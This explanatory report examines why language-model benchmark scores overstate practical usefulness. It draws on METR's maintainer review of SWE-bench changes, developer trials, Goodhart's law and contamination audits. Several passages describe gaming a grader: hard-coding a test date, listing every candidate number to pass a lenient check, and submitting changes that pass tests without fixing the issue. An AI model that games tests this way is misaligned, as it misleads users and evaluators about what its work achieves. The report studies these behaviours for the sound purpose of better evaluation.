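# Evaluation paradoxes in large language models: why test scores and practical usefulness come apart

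## What a test of a language model claims to show

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict the next word or piece of a word in a very large body of writing, then train it further on examples and ratings so that it follows instructions and holds a conversation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do many programs that write software or search documents. Nobody can tell from the training what a given model will be able to do, so developers, buyers and regulators have to test it. Much of this testing uses benchmarks.

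A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The word comes from land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove cut into a surface as a reference point for heights (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025). Benchmarks became established in AI in the late 1980s. DARPA, the US defence research agency, had funded research that promised a great deal and wanted to know whether anyone was making progress. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes how the agency set concrete problems, published data for building solutions, and scored the results on data that the builders had not seen. Companies now advertise new models by their benchmark scores, and under the European Union's AI Act benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models count as a systemic risk.

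### From a question to a score

Suppose someone wants to know whether a model can help with household money, and writes five problems. In one, the rent is 640 euros a month and rises by 5 per cent from July, and the model has to work out what the tenant pays over the calendar year. This problem is the task. The prompt is the exact text given to the model, here the problem plus the instruction "reply with a number only". A grader then decides whether the model's answer passes. A grader can be a person, another model or a program's tests. Here it is an answer key and a line of code that compares the reply with the stored value, 7872 (six months at 640 and six at 672).

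Suppose three of the five replies match the key, one is wrong, and the reply to the rent problem reads "7,872 euros". The amount is right, but the characters differ from the key, so the code marks the reply as a failure. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and the score is the average, 60%. A grader that accepted the rent reply would have scored the same answers at 80%.

In general, for a model f, prompts x₁ to xₙ, stored answers y₁ to yₙ and a grader g that returns 1 or 0:

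score(f) = [g(f(x₁), y₁) + … + g(f(xₙ), yₙ)] / n

Freiesleben and Zezulka use the same average but count errors instead of passes. They distinguish it from the result to expect on new tasks of the same kind, which is what people actually want to know. They say the average can stand in for this expected result if three conditions hold: the tasks are independent of the model (so its developers did not train it on them), they are independent random draws from one population of tasks, and there are enough of them. Five tasks are too few, because if the true pass rate is 60%, chance alone typically moves the score by about 22 percentage points in either direction. With a thousand tasks, it moves the score by about 1.5 points. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, cites a similar estimate, 1 to 1.5%, for a well-known programming benchmark, and warns against ranking models by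 small differences in score without estimating the uncertainty.

### What the score stands in for

The score on those five problems is a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what one wants to know. The stored value 7872 is the ground truth, the answer the grader counts as correct. The ground truth for a sum is beyond dispute, but in other tasks it is often disputable. ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, allowed one correct label per picture, yet by one estimate that Freiesleben and Zezulka cite, about a fifth of the pictures have several plausible labels. For concepts like fairness or offensive language, there may be no stable correct answer to store.

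Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The term comes from psychology, where a "construct" is a quantity that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the capabilities of language models in the same way. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Bean, Kearns and colleagues, separates a test into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is mathematical reasoning in several steps, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. The claim is then about the phenomenon. Validity can be lost at each step from the phenomenon to the metric, because each step leaves something out. *Measuring what Matters* also discusses AIME, a mathematics competition that contestants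 sit without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's success there does not predict how it will do with awkward ones.

Since the 1950s, psychologists have also checked what a test measures by comparing its results with those of other tests. Two tests of the same ability should agree with each other (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of something else (discriminant validity). In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the model rankings from the 48 that gave usable ones. Benchmarks of "reasoning" agreed with benchmarks of "knowledge" about as well as with one another. BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like other tests of bias. Its items help explain this result. In one, John and Maria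 often go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that the text does not give enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

The result from Desai and colleagues is a reason not to assume that a benchmark measures the ability it is named after. It doesn't show that the tests measure nothing. Desai and colleagues point out that they did not remove the effect of general ability, and strong models may be good at both reasoning and knowledge.

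### How well people build these tests

Bean and colleagues conducted the largest review of common benchmarking practice. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences, and narrowed them to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models or substantially changed one. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then coded the papers using the same list of questions.

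| What the reviewers looked for | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Evidence offered for construct validity | 53.4% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results | 16.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested. Other papers gave no definition, so roughly four in ten benchmarks have one that is both stated and widely agreed. The figure for validity evidence is, if anything, too high, since it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design was closer to what users want.

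Two reviewers coding the same paper for the review agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference, some of which are influential. And a benchmark can be valid even if the paper introducing it gives no argument for its validity. Still, when buyers assume a benchmark is valid, often nobody has tried to show that it is.

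Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gathered about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that were mainly about problems with benchmarks (an earlier version counted about 100). They started from one influential critique and followed citations outward. They sorted the complaints into nine groups, including poor documentation, weak construct validity, gaming, commercial pressure and saturation, which occurs when the best models score too high for a test to distinguish them. Because they looked for criticism, the total doesn't show how common any fault is, but the individual findings are more informative. One study of 24 prominent benchmarks found that only four came with scripts for reproducing the results. Another compared medical benchmarks with the needs clinicians had stated and found no benchmark for the tasks they wanted most urgently.

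### When a bad result is a paradox

Tests often fail to predict how AI performs in the real world, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as cited in *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. This failure is a problem, but it is not in itself a paradox.

In *What, exactly, is a paradox?*, the philosopher William Lycan (2010) defines a paradox as a set of propositions that are each very plausible but cannot all be true. Resolving it means deciding, on principled grounds, which of them to give up. Quine had earlier defined a paradox as an apparently successful argument for an absurd conclusion. Lycan objects that the direction of an argument is only a matter of presentation, since anyone who finds the conclusion incredible can reverse the argument and reject a premise.

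In this report, an evaluation paradox is a case in which plausible premises about a test lead to a conclusion that observation contradicts. Eriksson and colleagues recount an example from medical imaging. A model identified collapsed lungs on X-rays with high accuracy, but it was detecting chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition, which were visible in most of the positive training images. When researchers removed the images with drains, performance dropped by more than 20%. The premises are that the model labelled the images correctly and that anything that labels such images correctly can recognise a collapsed lung. Together they imply that the model could recognise a collapsed lung, which it could not. The second premise is false, but it seems plausible because it is true of radiologists.

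Some companies advertised their AI tools for legal research as free of hallucinations, meaning made-up or false statements. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries, as Reynolds (2026) notes in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. The companies had based their advertisements on how they built the tools, not on measurements of how often the tools erred. Customers had reason to be annoyed, but the finding was only a disappointment, because nobody had to abandon a well-supported belief. It is also a disappointment when a model scores 60% and then gets two in five of its users' questions wrong, as the score would lead one to expect.

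The line isn't sharp. On Lycan's account paradox comes in degrees, and a set of only mildly plausible propositions makes only a mild one.

### The argument from score to use

Someone who picks a model because of its score is relying on an argument, usually without spelling it out. It starts from the fact that the model scored high on a benchmark, and it needs eight premises:

1. Work that passes the grader is useful work.
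2. The score is due to ability and not to exposure to the test.
3. The form of the test does not make the result.
4. Whoever passes has the understanding the test names.
5. The average holds for the next case.
6. A judge's approval marks correctness.
7. The ability survives use by a real person.
8. The user notices failures.

The conclusion is that the model will serve its users well.

A tenant reads that a model scored 95% on a longer version of the household-money test, and asks it what next year's rent will be. The score is a good guide for this tenant only if several things are true. An answer that matches the key must be one the tenant can act on (1). The model must have earned its score by working out the sums, not by having seen the questions and answers in its training data (2), and it must do as well without four options to choose from or an instruction to reply with only a number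 (3). It must understand rent increases well enough to handle a lease that words them in an unfamiliar way (4). The 95% is also an average over many problems, and the tenant's lease may be of a kind the model gets wrong (5). If the tenant then asks whether to sign, there is no key to check the advice against. Scores for such advice depend on the approval of a person or another model, so approval must go with being right (6). The tenant must also supply the relevant facts and read the reply correctly, neither of which matters when a model takes a test alone, and this is why a trial of medical chatbots is important later in the report (7). Finally, the tenant must notice when the model is wrong (8).

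If premise 8 were true, failures of the other seven would do fairly little harm, because a user who catches every bad answer mostly loses time. Those failures become dangerous when the user lacks the knowledge, time or access needed to tell a right output from a wrong one.

The argument is easy to accept because each of its eight premises is reasonable on its own, but it can still be weak. If each premise holds with probability 0.9, independently of the others, all eight hold with probability 0.43. Without independence, the probability could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9, depending on how the failures overlap. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare such inferences to the spans of a bridge, because one failure can be enough to undermine the conclusion.

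Reynolds states the principle that warrant for each of two inferences does not guarantee warrant for the two in sequence. For example, a developer may have good evidence that a base model answers legal questions when given the relevant text. A law firm may have equally good evidence that memos from a search-assisted product are sound after its lawyers have reviewed them. Both studies concern "legal work", but they tested different systems on different tasks, and the firm's result does not depend on the developer's benchmark.

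A defender of benchmarks can reply that most people only want them to help choose between models. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet with new pictures, models did 11% to 14% worse but ranked in the same order. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet rankings support claims about progress that the raw scores do not. That seems right, and it supports using benchmarks to compare models. But it does little to help a tenant who has already chosen a model and wants to know whether its answer is correct.

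When a model scores high but its users fare badly, either at least one of the eight premises is false for that case or the observation is mistaken. The following sections examine the premises in order. Programming comes first because automatic tests often grade the code, and other programmers can judge afterwards whether it was worth having.

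## High scores and little practical use: the case of programming

Open-source software projects keep public lists of faults and requests, called issues. To resolve an issue, someone changes the code and submits the change as a pull request. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, then reads the change and decides whether to merge it into the code that everybody uses. The same change can therefore have two graders, a program that runs tests on it within minutes and a maintainer who judges whether it belongs in the project. According to Premise 1 of the argument from score to use, work that passes the grader is useful, so we would expect the two graders to agree.

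### How hidden tests grade a change

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 issues from 12 open-source projects. A human programmer has already fixed each issue, and the project has merged the fix. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and edits the code without seeing the tests that will grade it. Some tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check that the model has fixed the issue. Others passed both before and after the human fix, so they check that the model hasn't broken anything else. The model's change must pass all of these tests.

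Suppose a calendar program crashes when someone enters 29 February 2024, and a hidden test uses that date. A model could pass the test by correcting the program's rule for leap years or by adding a line that accepts only that date. A maintainer who read the added line would see that 29 February 2028 will still crash the program. Because maintainers will have to look after the code, they also check things that tests rarely cover, such as whether the change follows the project's conventions, whether it duplicates existing code, and whether anyone will understand it in three years.

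### What maintainers thought of passing changes

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, published a direct comparison of the two graders. It recruited four active maintainers from three projects in the benchmark: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (which produces documentation) and one from pytest (a testing tool). These projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and 47 of the original human fixes, without being told who had written each one. They either accepted each change or asked for revisions, and gave their main reason for any rejection.

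METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failed changes, covering 27 issues, and found that valid work had failed the tests on only one of those issues.

The human fixes gave METR a baseline. Every one of them had been good enough to merge once, yet the maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time. They rated the average human fix as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so much of the disagreement seems to be about finishing touches. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

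corrected rate = share of the model's changes accepted / share of human changes accepted

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes and 68% of the human fixes, the model's corrected rate is 34 / 68 = 50%. The test scores need no such correction, because all the human fixes pass the tests.

After the correction, the test scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rates, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points. According to METR, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even allowing for noise in their decisions.

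The correction is reasonable, but it assumes that maintainers reject good AI-written changes as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad change by mistake. If they accepted one bad change in ten, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that about 41% of the model's changes were good, not 50%. The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 fixes. Because of chance alone, the true acceptance rate for human fixes could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. If the rate were 55%, the gap would shrink to between 15 and 20 points.

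The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest and Sphinx had one reviewer each, so the variation could reflect differences between reviewers as much as differences between projects.

Maintainers gave three main reasons for turning down changes that had passed the tests:

- The change did not properly resolve the issue, or it had bugs.
- It broke other code in the project.
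- The code was poor: too long, badly styled or out of line with the project's standards.

The mix of these reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more changes accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more that passed the tests without properly resolving the issue. Claude 4 Opus got few more changes accepted than its predecessor, but more of its failures were due only to quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly on quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

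Premise 1 can therefore fail for two different reasons. If a change passes the tests but does not resolve the issue, the tests missed something they were meant to check. A badly written change may do what the tests require, but code has to do more than pass tests to be useful to a project.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet it was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant being accepted by the maintainers. These figures are rough because few of the benchmark's tasks are very short or very long, but METR is confident that the tests overstate the horizon by a lot. It is much less confident that the gap is growing. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly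 than the test scores, but when METR kept only the models that were the best available on release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

METR lists other limits. It studied part of one benchmark and one way of running the models. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally rely on, the issues were old, and a reviewer might have recognised a fix that the project had already merged. METR also asked reviewers not to hold missing tests against a change, which favoured the models. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the size of the gap may well differ for the models of late 2026.

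### One attempt and no feedback

Each model had a single attempt, whereas human programmers usually submit a change, read the reviewer's comments and revise it. For this reason, METR does not claim that the models were incapable of passing review, and it thinks that better prompting could resolve many of the remaining problems. This seems right, especially for complaints about quality, because a comment such as "use the function we already have for this" is easy to act on. A model that received it might well produce an acceptable change on its second try.

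The study is therefore weak evidence about what models can do with help, but much better evidence about what a test score means, because the score also comes from work done without a reviewer's comments. A score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified does not mean that a model resolves 60% of issues to the project's satisfaction, even if it could do so after two rounds of comments. Those comments take a maintainer's time, and only someone who can read the code can write them. A shop owner who can't read code can tell the model that the shop's website still crashes after a repair, but not that the repair has made the next fault more likely.

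### When developers refuse to work without the tool

A model could save its users time even if half of its changes needed more work. METR tested this more directly in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in their own projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them faster. The slowdown surprised METR and other experts, because the best models at the time could complete 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR now says that the gap between test results and maintainers' judgements makes the slowdown slightly less surprising.

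That trial tested tools from the first half of 2025, so its result is now dated. In August 2025 METR began a second trial, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. METR (2026) published the estimates in February but warned that they were unreliable.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
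| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later estimates suggest a modest speedup, though both confidence intervals include zero effect. The estimates are also less reliable because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before declined to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. METR thinks the lower pay, down from $150 an hour in the first trial, also made a difference. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they were holding back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

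A trial can greatly understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Five take 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI, and the other five take 4 hours either way. All ten would take 120 hours by hand and 30 with AI, a saving of 75%. If the developer submits only one of the long tasks along with the five short ones, the totals are 40 hours and 22 hours, and the measured saving drops to 45%. If the developer submits none of the long tasks, the measured saving is zero.

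Paradoxically, a tool can become harder to evaluate once it is very useful, even though large effects are normally easier to detect. People refuse to give up such a tool for the sake of a comparison, and the tasks on which it helps most are the first to be left out of the trial. The tool's usefulness therefore affects who takes part and which tasks they bring. As a result, an estimate near zero could come from a useless tool or from one that developers are unwilling to work without.

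METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the benefit, and that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier. It calls its data only very weak evidence for the size of the increase. That caution is sensible, because the refusals don't prove a large speedup. Developers in the first trial also thought, wrongly, that AI was speeding them up, and people may prefer a tool because it makes work less tiring. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which could refer to either speed or comfort.

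METR is considering shorter and more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, and trials in which everyone works on fixed tasks. Another option is to have each developer work either always with AI or always without it. Developers could then no longer hold back particular tasks, but those keenest on AI would have even more reason not to take part.

### From more code to more software

Company records avoid this problem because nobody has to stop using the tool. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company roughly met this goal, with monthly pull requests per active developer rising from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor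 of 2.09.

Not all of this increase was necessarily due to AI. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after taking up AI tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. On their cautious estimate, a developer's own use of AI multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once in early 2026. It may have come from AI too, for example through better models or automatic reviewers, but the data don't show whether it did. The tools were also not assigned at random, so the developers who used AI most may have been the most productive anyway.

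He and colleagues found little sign that developers gamed the target in the obvious way, by splitting one piece of work into several pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones did not rise, so there was no sudden collapse in quality. But He and colleagues say these checks do not measure the value of the added code.

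Human review became less common over the same period. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automatic reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. METR had used a maintainer's decision as the better measure of code quality, but at this company that measure was getting weaker because there was too much code for people to read. A merged pull request in April 2026 had often received less human scrutiny than one in early 2025. The lack of reviewing time also limits the benefit of feedback, since a second attempt helps only if somebody has time to comment on the first.

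The company was close to a best case because it was keen on AI, set no limit on spending for the tools and had a lot of recent code. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in projects created since 2022. In older projects, the estimated increase was 12%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined how much of the extra code becomes software that someone uses. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and measured activity at successive stages of the work. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: automatic completion, assistants that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task.

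| What they counted | Multiple after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for use) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by treating each stage as a combination of what the previous stage delivers and the human effort needed to turn it into something finished. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. With inputs x (code) and h (human effort), both starting at 1 and given equal weight, such a stage produces

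output = (½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but any weights lead to a ceiling.

Counting releases understates the gain in output if each release now contains more improvements than before. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The supply of new apps has grown since mid-2025, strongly in some marketplaces and hardly at all in one, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any. A larger share of new apps than before finds almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, but the data don't show which. These figures exclude software that companies write for themselves or sell to other companies, so they would not include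 the gains at the company that He and colleagues studied.

AI is still useful to programmers, since a 30% rise in releases is a large effect for a new tool. But that rise is much smaller than the 180% increase in commits or the 17-fold increase in lines of code. Passing tests belongs to the early stages of software production, where AI has had its largest effect.

### Beyond programming

Few other jobs have anything like a pull request, so the evidence elsewhere is patchier. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, collected 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law in which systems did well on standard measures and disappointed in use. They sort the failures into three types:

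- Proxy displacement: people treat a proxy as if it were the thing they care about. In one study, nearly 40% of the programs that a coding assistant wrote had security vulnerabilities, which a test of whether the code works does not look for.
- Temporal collapse: people take success in the moment for lasting ability. Students may finish more exercises with a chatbot and remember no more of the material later.
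- Distributional concealment: a good average hides a group or setting that does badly.

METR's result is a clear example of proxy displacement, and the difference between new and old projects at He and colleagues' company shows how an average can hide differences between projects. Mondal and Bhardwaj's collection of failures is weaker evidence, because they are arguing for a new way of evaluating AI and a list of failures cannot show how common failure is. Several of their examples also don't involve language models, such as a hospital system for predicting sepsis that missed 67% of cases. They propose measuring utility directly, as the difference between what a person can achieve after using a system and what the same person could achieve before or without it. METR tried to do roughly this with developers, and its second trial shows how hard it can be to observe what people achieve without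 the system.

Another response is to make the test more like the job. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), a team led from the University of California, Berkeley, built Agents' Last Exam from projects that professionals had already completed, often over days or weeks. It has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, from brain imaging to architecture. The model works on a virtual computer with the software that people in the field use, and a program compares the result with a reference that the model cannot see. When the paper appeared in June 2026, the strongest system, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, but below 50% on the easiest tier of the new exam and under 10% on the hardest.

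Scores have risen since. In July, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) gave the best overall pass rate as 26.2%. In late November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* with 45.9%. Version 1.1 has its own set of 122 public tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Comparing two OpenAI models on that same set is fairer, and there GPT-5.6 Sol passed 30.3% and the later GPT-6 Astra 42.6%. With 122 tasks, chance alone typically moves a score by about 4.5 points, so the order of the top few models is unreliable.

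The leaderboard also reports a score with partial credit, on which Gemini 4 Carbon reaches 77.4%. How useful a partly correct result is depends on who receives it. An engineer may be glad to get a circuit board layout that needs one correction, but a client who can't find the mistake may be worse off than with no layout at all.

More realistic tasks do not remove the doubt about premise 1. Sun and colleagues admit only tasks whose results a program can check. They would reject "design a role-playing game with monsters" because it has no objective target, but accept reproducing a particular existing game. This rule is sensible for a benchmark, but it excludes much of the work professionals do for clients, who often can't say in advance exactly what the right result would be. Some benchmark builders seem to be trying to grade more than function. Snorkel AI, which helped fund the Berkeley benchmark,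 also lists Senior SWE-bench, which reports a "tasteful solve rate". Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest rate, at 39.3%.

A low score can also mislead if nobody knows how people would do on the same tasks. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, had 12 junior accountants attempt four simplified tasks from an accounting benchmark. They scored about 37% on average, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 got all 20 of its attempts right, each in under ten minutes. Barton works for Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers and builds benchmarks, including this one. The result shows that a model which fails part of a hard benchmark may still beat the people who would otherwise do the work, but the tasks were too few and too well defined to show that a firm could do without its junior accountants.

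Most jobs have no benchmark score to interpret. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched the contents of 29 benchmarks to the US government's list of 18,797 work tasks. Only 924 of the tasks, about 5%, had at least five benchmark questions, and Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. Mercor calls these figures provisional and says they understate coverage, since it left out many benchmarks, including those that the best models have already mastered. The results also depend heavily on how coverage is counted. *toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, a summary of research on the same question, reports that the benchmarks in that research together touched 56.5% of work activities.

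The uneven coverage is easier to establish. Mercor found benchmarks for 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations but for only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations, even though it had limited the number of benchmarks per field to keep programming from dominating. *AI Agents for Human Work* maps benchmarks for AI agents onto the US labour market and finds that they concentrate on programming, while 92.4% of employment lies elsewhere. Even within one office, Mercor's benchmarks cover lawyers' tasks heavily and legal secretaries' tasks hardly at all, although AI could affect both jobs to a similar degree.

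## Tests that lose their meaning once developers aim at them

Premise 2 of the argument from score to use is that a model's score comes from ability rather than exposure to the test. There is good reason to doubt this, because high scores help developers sell their models, and many benchmarks' questions and answers are on the public internet, where developers get much of their training data.

### Goodhart's law

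The British economist Charles Goodhart stated what is now called Goodhart's law in the 1970s, while writing about monetary policy. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) quote his original wording in *The Leaderboard Illusion*: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The better-known version is shorter, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

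Goodhart wrote, more exactly, that the regularity collapses. Suppose that among fifty models whose developers had never heard of the household-money test, the ones with higher scores also gave tenants better advice. The score would then be a fair guide to the advice. The correlation held because those models could score high only by being good with money problems. Once developers look for any way to raise the score, they will find methods that raise it and nothing else, and these often take fewer resources.

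This creates an evaluation paradox when a new model outscores earlier ones but its users find it no better, even though higher-scoring models have been better in the past. That correlation was found among models built for other purposes, and it need not hold for models built to score well. Goodhart wrote only that regularities "tend" to collapse, so researchers have to measure case by case how far a benchmark's scores have diverged from ability.

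### Four ways to raise a score

A developer who wanted a better result on the household-money test, without a model that is better with household money, could get it in four ways:

- Leaked answers: the rent problem and its answer, 7872, are in the training data, so the model can give the number without doing the sum. This is contamination, and it often happens by accident.
- Training on the type of task: the developer trains the model on thousands of other short problems about rents and loans, all with the instruction to reply with a number only. The model has never seen the test, but it has had a lot of practice at tests like it.
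- Choosing which results to publish: the developer tests twenty versions of the model and announces the best score, part of which is luck.
- Exploiting a weak grader: if the code accepts any reply that contains the stored value, a model can pass by listing every whole number from 7,000 to 8,000.

Leaks are hard to rule out, because a developer who deletes exact copies of the test questions may miss reworded ones. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 demonstration in which fine-tuning brought a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, small for its time, to about the level of GPT-4 on popular benchmarks.

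Developers openly train models on the types of task that benchmarks contain, and this is not cheating. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way of choosing training texts by their similarity to benchmark questions. A program converts the questions and a sample of the texts into points in a shared space, where similar writing lies close together. It scores each sampled text by its closeness to the questions, then trains a classifier to score the billions of remaining texts. A model trained on the selected texts may really be better at such questions, but that would not show that it is better at anything else.

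### When scores run out of room

A benchmark can also stop being informative without anybody gaming it. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, was used for years to test new methods, but Freiesleben and Zezulka report that accuracy has reached about 99.87%, which leaves about 13 mistakes on its 10,000 test images. This is called saturation. A difference of two or three images between models is very weak evidence that one reads handwriting better than the other.

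A model that answers every question correctly may still score below 100%. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, it scores 95%. A model that scores 97% must have given some of the key's wrong answers, which raises the question of how it arrived at them.

### Two audits of programming tests

SWE-bench, the benchmark of real programming issues, went through all of this in three years. The original version appeared in 2023, and many of its tests could reject a correct fix. OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and in August 2024 it released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Most leading developers then reported their scores on it. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. It was unclear whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

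OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they raised. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too strict about how the model should write its solution. In one task, the model had to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data to expect. The human programmer's fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests load that function by name. The name doesn't appear in the task description, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check anything. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work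 that the task description left out. For example, one human programmer's change repaired three faults in a mathematical function, but the task description included only one of them and the tests checked all three. Another 5.1% had assorted problems.

The 59.4% figure covers only tasks that a strong model kept failing, where one would expect to find bad tests. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, and the true share may be higher because OpenAI did not audit the rest. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated the error rate at 5% to 10% on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. METR's maintainers found good work among the failures on only one of 27 issues, but they judged particular changes, whereas OpenAI's engineers asked whether the tests could fail a good change.

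OpenAI also checked whether models had memorized the tasks. It gave GPT-5 the description, human fix and tests for each task, and had it prompt three other models for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the human fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix, down to the line numbers, from only the task's identification number. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5 could have revealed the answers in its prompts, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for this. The audit shows that contamination was widespread among models, but OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks each model had memorized, so the effect on scores is unclear.

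However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the 500 tasks, worth 6.2 points, that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone, which suggests that it remembered some of the fixes. In one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not specify. The model's written reasoning mentions that the project added this parameter in a later version. Strict tests and leaks therefore make each other worse, because remembering the fix lets a model use the required name and pass a test that a capable model would otherwise fail.

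OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the public part of Pro has 731 tasks in four programming languages, compared with 500 in one language for Verified. OpenAI had also found some contamination in Pro, but much less than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

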